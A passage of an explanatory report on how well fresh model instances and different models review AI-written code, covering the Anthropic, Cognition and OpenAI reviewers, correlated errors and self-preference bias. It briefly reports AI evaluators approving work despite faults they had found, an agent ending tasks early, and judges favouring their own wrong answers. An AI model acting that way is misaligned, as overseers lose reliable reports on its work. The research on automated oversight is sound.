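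The agents communicated through files. The evaluator had helped set the generator's goals, so it had the requirements, unlike Song's reviewers that were given only the work.

The engineer asked both this system and a single agent for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the game didn't work because the characters on the screen didn't respond to any key press. The full system produced a playable game with some flaws, including a wall too high to jump over. It also cost more than 20 times as much.

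The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the planner had also turned one sentence into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work, and the generator had far more computation for building them. The engineer reports no run with the planner but without the evaluator, and none in which the generator reviewed its own finished features at similar length.

The separate evaluator was too lenient as well. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. The engineer thinks it is far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Part of the advantage may be practical,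 since a developer can make a reviewer harsher without making the author more hesitant.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the division into rounds and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability, such as building a music production program, which took about four hours and $124. The generator had tested the program before handing it over, but the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round of review, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the range of tasks that justify an evaluator has probably shifted again.

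### Devin Review

Cognition makes Devin, an autonomous coding agent that submits its code as pull requests. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, a post by its co-founder Walden Yan, who had argued against building multi-agent systems ten months earlier. Yan now accepts a narrower class of them. As Cognition summarises the post, additional agents can contribute intelligence as long as only one agent writes. A reviewer fits this rule because it comments on the code and leaves the editing to the author.

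ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a third-party summary of Yan's post, reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. The reviewer does not see Devin's conversation or the specification.

Cognition argues that a language model has no ego to protect, so a model reviewing its own code does not have the conflict of interest that a person would. Khullar and colleagues measured a self-attribution bias that counts against this argument when the review happens in the same conversation, but hardly at all when it happens in a new one.

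Another reason is that a reviewer without the specification has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question something the author took for granted. For example, if a user asked for an insecure design, Devin may have followed the instruction, while a reviewer that never saw the instruction may object. The last reason, perhaps the most important according to ZenML, is that the reviewer works with a much shorter context.

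The two-bug average counts findings and doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many bugs the pull requests contained. ZenML also reports no false alarm rate. It is also unclear from this average how many of the same bugs Devin would have found if asked to check its work in its own session. The severity figure depends on how the reviewer labels its findings. Cognition's product documentation, *Devin Review*, describes severe bugs as "high-confidence issues" that need immediate attention. Song's experiment showed that such labels are only a rough guide.

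ZenML also reports that Devin and its reviewer often go through several cycles and find new bugs in each. Devin edits the code between reviews, so its reviewer can catch bugs that the fixes introduced, whereas Song's second reviewers read unchanged work.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, with additional training for reviewing. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

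The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. These rates are a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct but trivial comment, and may change the code in response to a false one, especially since authors often made the changes with help from Codex. The rates don't cover any bugs in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comments.

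To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues used bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs using a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. At every budget, the reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in people's code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The test excludes bugs the earlier model missed, so actual recall is probably lower.

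Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on code from both sources. The acceptance rates support this conclusion better than the recall results do. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the new session, because the reviewer always worked separately from the author.

### Long contexts, resets and compaction

A new session also gives the reviewer a shorter context, which could help even if another model or a person wrote the work. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming assistant Claude Code, warns that a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens and that Claude may forget earlier instructions or make more mistakes as its context fills. Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* gives the same reason for splitting large jobs among agents that each start with a fresh context.

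ZenML traces the problem to attention, the calculation by which a model draws on earlier text when it predicts the next word. Attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so tokens compete for influence. If one relevant token has score $s$ and each of $n$ other tokens has score 0, the relevant token's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

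If the relevant token has a score of 8, it gets 37% of the weight among 5,000 other tokens, Song's upper figure for a finished piece of work, and 6% among 50,000, Song's figure for a typical session. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel and can learn to separate relevant text more sharply. A score of 15 would keep the weight at about 98% even with 50,000 other tokens. The formula shows how irrelevant text can take weight away from an important line, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model loses.

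The developers' accounts do not fill that gap, because none measures how many errors a reviewer finds at different context lengths. Luo and colleagues and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* report mixed results, but their experiments do not fill it either, because they changed the content of the history along with its length. To separate length from authorship, a researcher could give a new reviewer an equally long conversation about an unrelated task and see whether it misses more errors.

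Developers have two main ways to handle a full context. In compaction, the system replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the system starts a new agent with an empty context and gives it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction is simpler, while a reset works only if the file contains everything the next agent needs.

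The engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which the engineer calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so the earlier system relied on resets. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineer went back to compaction. Opus 4.6 then worked coherently for more than two hours without having its work divided into rounds. How much a shorter context helps therefore depends on the model, and the benefit seems to be shrinking for building software. The engineer did not test whether it is also shrinking for review.

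Compaction is also a poor substitute for a fresh review. The summary preserves the author's main decisions, so a reviewer in the compacted session still starts from the author's view of the work. The handoff file in a reset can bias a reviewer in the same way if it describes a feature as finished and correct. A file for a reviewer should therefore include what the user wanted and how to run the program, but not the author's opinion of the result.

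### What a new reviewer needs

The best evidence on what to give a reviewer comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who had people judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A change can look wrong because the function that makes it safe is in another file. Training the model for review improved its reviews further.

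Running a program can require a lot of knowledge about it. On the Latent Space podcast *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan explained that an agent testing a change may have to start several services with the right versions of the code, log in as an administrator, switch on a hidden feature, or send a particular word in one of two open sessions. Some tests were too hard for any single model, so Cognition combined several models. A reviewer also cannot judge what its tools do not let it perceive. Claude cannot hear, which weakened the evaluator's feedback on the music program.

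Developers disagree about whether the reviewer should see the specification. Cognition withheld it so that the reviewer could question the request. Anthropic recommends showing the reviewer only the changes and a set of criteria, which can include the plan, but not the reasoning behind the code. The sample instructions in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* divide the review into passes for bugs, security, and compliance with the written specification and plan. This division suggests a compromise in which one new instance looks for bugs without the specification and another checks whether the code does what the user asked. The first could object to an insecure request, and the second could notice a missing feature.

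Permanent instruction files can supply some of the missing context with little effort. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and Cognition lets teams write a REVIEW.md file for its reviewer. A team whose partner accepts only two-digit years could record that there, and new reviewers would have a reason not to report code that uses them as a bug. *AI in the PR review loop* describes a workflow that adds a correction to CLAUDE.md when a review flags the same mistake a second time. The files have to stay short because Claude may ignore rules in a long one.

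Some automated reviews build on earlier ones. After checking a pull request once, Devin Review usually examines only later changes and carries its earlier findings forward. This saves money, but a mistaken judgement can persist into the next review.

### Who judges the findings

Even a well-equipped reviewer will sometimes misread the intent and report a deliberate choice as a bug. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. They treat a finding as worth reporting when its expected value is positive:

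$$V = P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of being right and would save an hour of later repairs. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. Reporting it then saves an average of 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. With these times, the reviewer should report the finding whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. If a correct finding would save only 10 minutes, reporting it never produces a net saving, even when the reviewer is certain.

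The wording of the request affects how many false alarms a reviewer raises. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An author who acts on all of them adds needless layers of code and tests for situations that cannot occur. Anthropic advises telling the reviewer to report only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

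According to ZenML, Cognition's coding agent, Devin, uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which review findings on its code to act on, so that it does not undo something the user asked for, take on unrelated work or argue with the reviewer indefinitely. On Latent Space, Yan described tuning Devin to fix some comments at once and to answer others by saying that the reviewer is wrong. In some accounts, the session that opened a pull request now fixes what it can before people see the findings as individual comments. Devin Review then posts only the findings that the session could not fix, along with a list of those it did.

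The model that wrote the code is best placed to judge whether a finding conflicts with the user's instructions, because it has the conversation. But it is poor at judging whether its own code is faulty, and letting it dismiss findings brings back the leniency that the new session was meant to avoid. A developer could let it reject a finding only if it can cite a specific user instruction or test output, and send any other disagreement to a person, who may be the only one able to say what the request meant.

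Some systems can now approve code changes without a person. Cognition is testing an Autoapprover, which checks whether a change matches the author's stated intent, keeps the code maintainable and avoids the risk of an outage or security incident. It reads its rules from the version of the code that the change would be merged into, so a pull request cannot rewrite the rules that govern its own approval. A person must review any change to those rules. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

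Yan described internal experiments in which Cognition dropped review altogether. Agents built products on top of one another's code, and every change was merged automatically. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, a single button might exist in ten places with slightly different colours, and changing it meant finding every copy.

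## What a new copy of the model still shares with the author

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it run on the same model. A new conversation removes the history but not the weights, so the reviewer has the same gaps in its knowledge as the author. It may also rate text like its own more favourably than other text.

### Mistakes that come from the weights

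A model picks each word partly at random, so it sometimes makes a mistake it would usually avoid, such as writing a loop that stops one step early. A new instance will often notice such a slip. Other mistakes come from gaps in the weights, either false facts or missing skills, which the new instance shares. If a model wrongly learned in training that a library function returns its results in alphabetical order, it will write code that relies on that order, and a new instance will approve the code because it has the same false information. Such gaps may be one reason why the small models in Tsui's tests corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors.

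Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors in general and reviews work that contains 100. If each review had an independent 70% chance of catching each error, one review would leave 30 errors and a second would leave 9. But suppose the same model wrote the work, and half of its errors are slips and half come from gaps. A new instance catches 70% of the slips but only 20% of the errors that come from gaps. After $n$ reviews by new instances, the number of errors left is

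$$50 \times 0.3^{\,n} + 50 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

| Who reviews the work | Slips left | Errors from gaps left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new instance | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Two new instances | 4.5 | 32 | 36.5 |
| A new instance, then an equally good model with none of the same gaps (catches 70% of both) | 4.5 | 12 | 16.5 |
| A new instance, then an equally good model with some of the same gaps (catches 70% of slips, 50% of the rest) | 4.5 | 20 | 24.5 |
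| A new instance, then a weaker model (catches 40% of slips, 30% of the rest) | 9 | 28 | 37 |

Most of the errors that remain after two new instances review the work come from gaps they share with the author. A third new instance would reduce the total to 27 errors. One new instance and one different model of similar ability would leave fewer, even if the two models shared some gaps. A weaker model would help no more than a second new instance. These rates are invented, and the real benefit depends on how much the gaps of different models overlap.

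### How far different models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. One Llama model and a later version that also reads images agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which gives an idea of how much near-copies share.

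A reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models against its answers, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

A standard formula from survey statistics translates shared errors into a number of independent opinions. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err on the same items), the judges are worth

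$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product data for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Two judges from one family are then worth 1.31 independent judges, and two from different families are worth 1.49. A second opinion from another family adds more, but only about half of what an independent one would.

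Judges from different model families still share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families and found them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At their average correlation of 0.39, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

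These figures concern votes, and a review works differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only a minority gives. In a review, an error that only one reviewer finds still counts, because the reviewer can point to it and somebody can check whether it is real.

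Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this kind of pooling by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and having eleven systems review them. The systems were general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in various settings, and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93.

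The seven errors that all eleven systems missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures the researchers had collected. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500. So the systems differed enough for pooling to help a great deal, but they still missed the same kind of error.

Most of this gain came from using different systems, so it is weak evidence about copies of one model. Litvak also ran the general models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs caught nothing new, though he did not vary the setting that controls randomness. He did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers were correct.

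Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found the same mix of different and shared weaknesses in two older open models. When they read the text of machine-learning papers without the figures, Pixtral Large caught 36% of the planted contradictions between numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither noticed any of the places where Alharbi had reversed a trend.

### Recognising and preferring its own text

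A reviewer with the same weights could also be biased towards the author's work. The leniency Khullar and colleagues measured came mainly from the position of the work in the conversation, so a new conversation should remove most of it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for a bias that doesn't depend on the conversation history. They showed a model a news article and two summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which the model had written.

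When shown two summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less accurate. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the other was written by a person. Recognition was harder when a model saw only one summary, as a reviewer normally would. Only GPT-4 then did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely accepted that any text was its own.

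Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognising its own text makes a model prefer it. Accuracy rose above 90% with 500 training examples, and the better a model recognised its text, the more it favoured that text. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, followed the same trend. When the researchers put false author labels on the summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary labelled with their own name on one of two news collections, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. The researchers accept that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

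A rival explanation is that models favour text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and it is usually low for the model's own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges favoured the less surprising of two answers whether or not they had written it. If this explanation is right, a model would also favour work by a closely related model, and hiding the author's name would not remove the bias. G. and Lindsey's finding that models are more certain of the next word when they read their own text also fits this explanation.

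*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations and found that predictability does not fully explain self-preference. Its measure of self-preference equals 1 when there is no bias. For the quarter of answers the judges found most predictable, the measure was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions. On programming problems, it rose to 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own. Recognition therefore seems to matter beyond predictability, at least for code, although models may recognise their own text partly by how predictable it is.

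### Whether the preference tracks quality

A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, programming and factual questions, where they could check the answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. On mathematics, when exactly one of two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time.

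But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom the one in error. Suppose it was right in 960 of 1,000 pairs with one correct answer. If it chose its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, almost 97% of its choices of its own answer would be correct, yet it would have chosen its own answer in 85% of the pairs where it was wrong. Those 40 pairs are the ones that matter for a reviewer. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, and it was smallest in models trained to reason at length.

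In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges back their own wrong answers because the answers are their own. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge backed it. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B backed its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so about 23 points were due to a preference for its own answers. On mathematics, it backed its own wrong answers slightly less often than other models'.

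Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the preference that judges showed for other models' wrong answers. The rest came from questions that the judges could not answer well themselves. After correction for this effect, larger models tended to keep more of the bias, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it less consistently than Chen, Wei and colleagues had found.

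Most of the apparent favouritism is therefore a form of the gap problem, because the missing skill that led the model to a wrong answer also stops it from seeing that the answer is wrong. A different model would help as a reviewer only if it had that skill.

Self-recognition could become a larger problem as models improve. Earlier results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one that looked best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most of them rarely said a text was theirs, and that their accuracy at naming its exact author was close to chance.

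Newer models do much better at a related task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, given a single text and no list of candidates, named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reviewer with this ability could often tell that a piece came from its own developer's models. None of the studies of self-preference covered these models, so it is unknown whether better recognition has made them more lenient.

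### A new instance compared with a different model

The largest comparison favours a different model as the judge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and judge solutions as correct or incorrect. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a system kept only the solutions the judge accepted. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

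The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged solutions from other models in the same family, and largest across families. Judges accepted more incorrect solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own work, partly because they had already rechecked it while solving the problem, which the Qwen3 models did in 96% of solutions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-review by strong models, because their own solutions had fewer errors to catch than those of most other models they judged.

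Song compared new instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 on the 30 pieces of work described earlier, which contained 150 planted errors. The table gives the results when the reviewers saw only the work.

| Reviewers | Planted errors found (of 150) |
|---|---|
| One new instance of Claude | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two new instances of Claude | 64 |
| One new instance of Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 |

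The mixed pair found 21 more errors than the two instances of Claude, a statistically significant difference. But the Claude review found far fewer errors in its other two runs, so any pair of Claude reviews included a weak one. On the 29 pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. So the advantage may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from its being a different model.

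Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. Reviews by two new instances of Claude overlapped by 52% on average. A new instance's review and a same-session review overlapped by 60%, so opening a new conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found. Using a different model had a larger effect. Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46%, and Claude and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by 37%, though some of the lower overlap could be due to the models finding different numbers of errors.

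Claude planted these errors, so it must have had the information to recognise many of them. The test would not include errors that come from gaps in its weights, so new instances probably do better on it than they would on Claude's own mistakes.

The new instance of Claude scored highest on code, while every other model scored higher on the tutorials. This may not reflect the reviewers' strengths, because many of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English and the matching program may have given them too little credit. A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song's keyword search found 136 reports, among the 1,995 false ones by GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, that wrongly described a feature or tool as non-existent.

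Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested review on the models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer with no memory of writing the draft then received it with the problem and submitted a final version. The reviewer could not run the code.

| Author | Reviewer | Programs right before review | Right after review | Fixed | Broken |
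|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

A new instance of Claude reviewed Claude's programs better than GPT-5.5 did. Each fixed three of the ten faulty programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 working ones. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required the reviewer to submit a complete program and included no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing.

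GPT-5.5's drafts had more faults. A new instance of the same model fixed 21 of the 33 faulty programs, so most of these mistakes did not come from gaps that would keep every copy from noticing them. Claude fixed 26 of the 33. Someone with access to both models would still have done slightly better by letting Claude write the programs without a review, which gave 106 right answers at about half the cost per problem of having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts.
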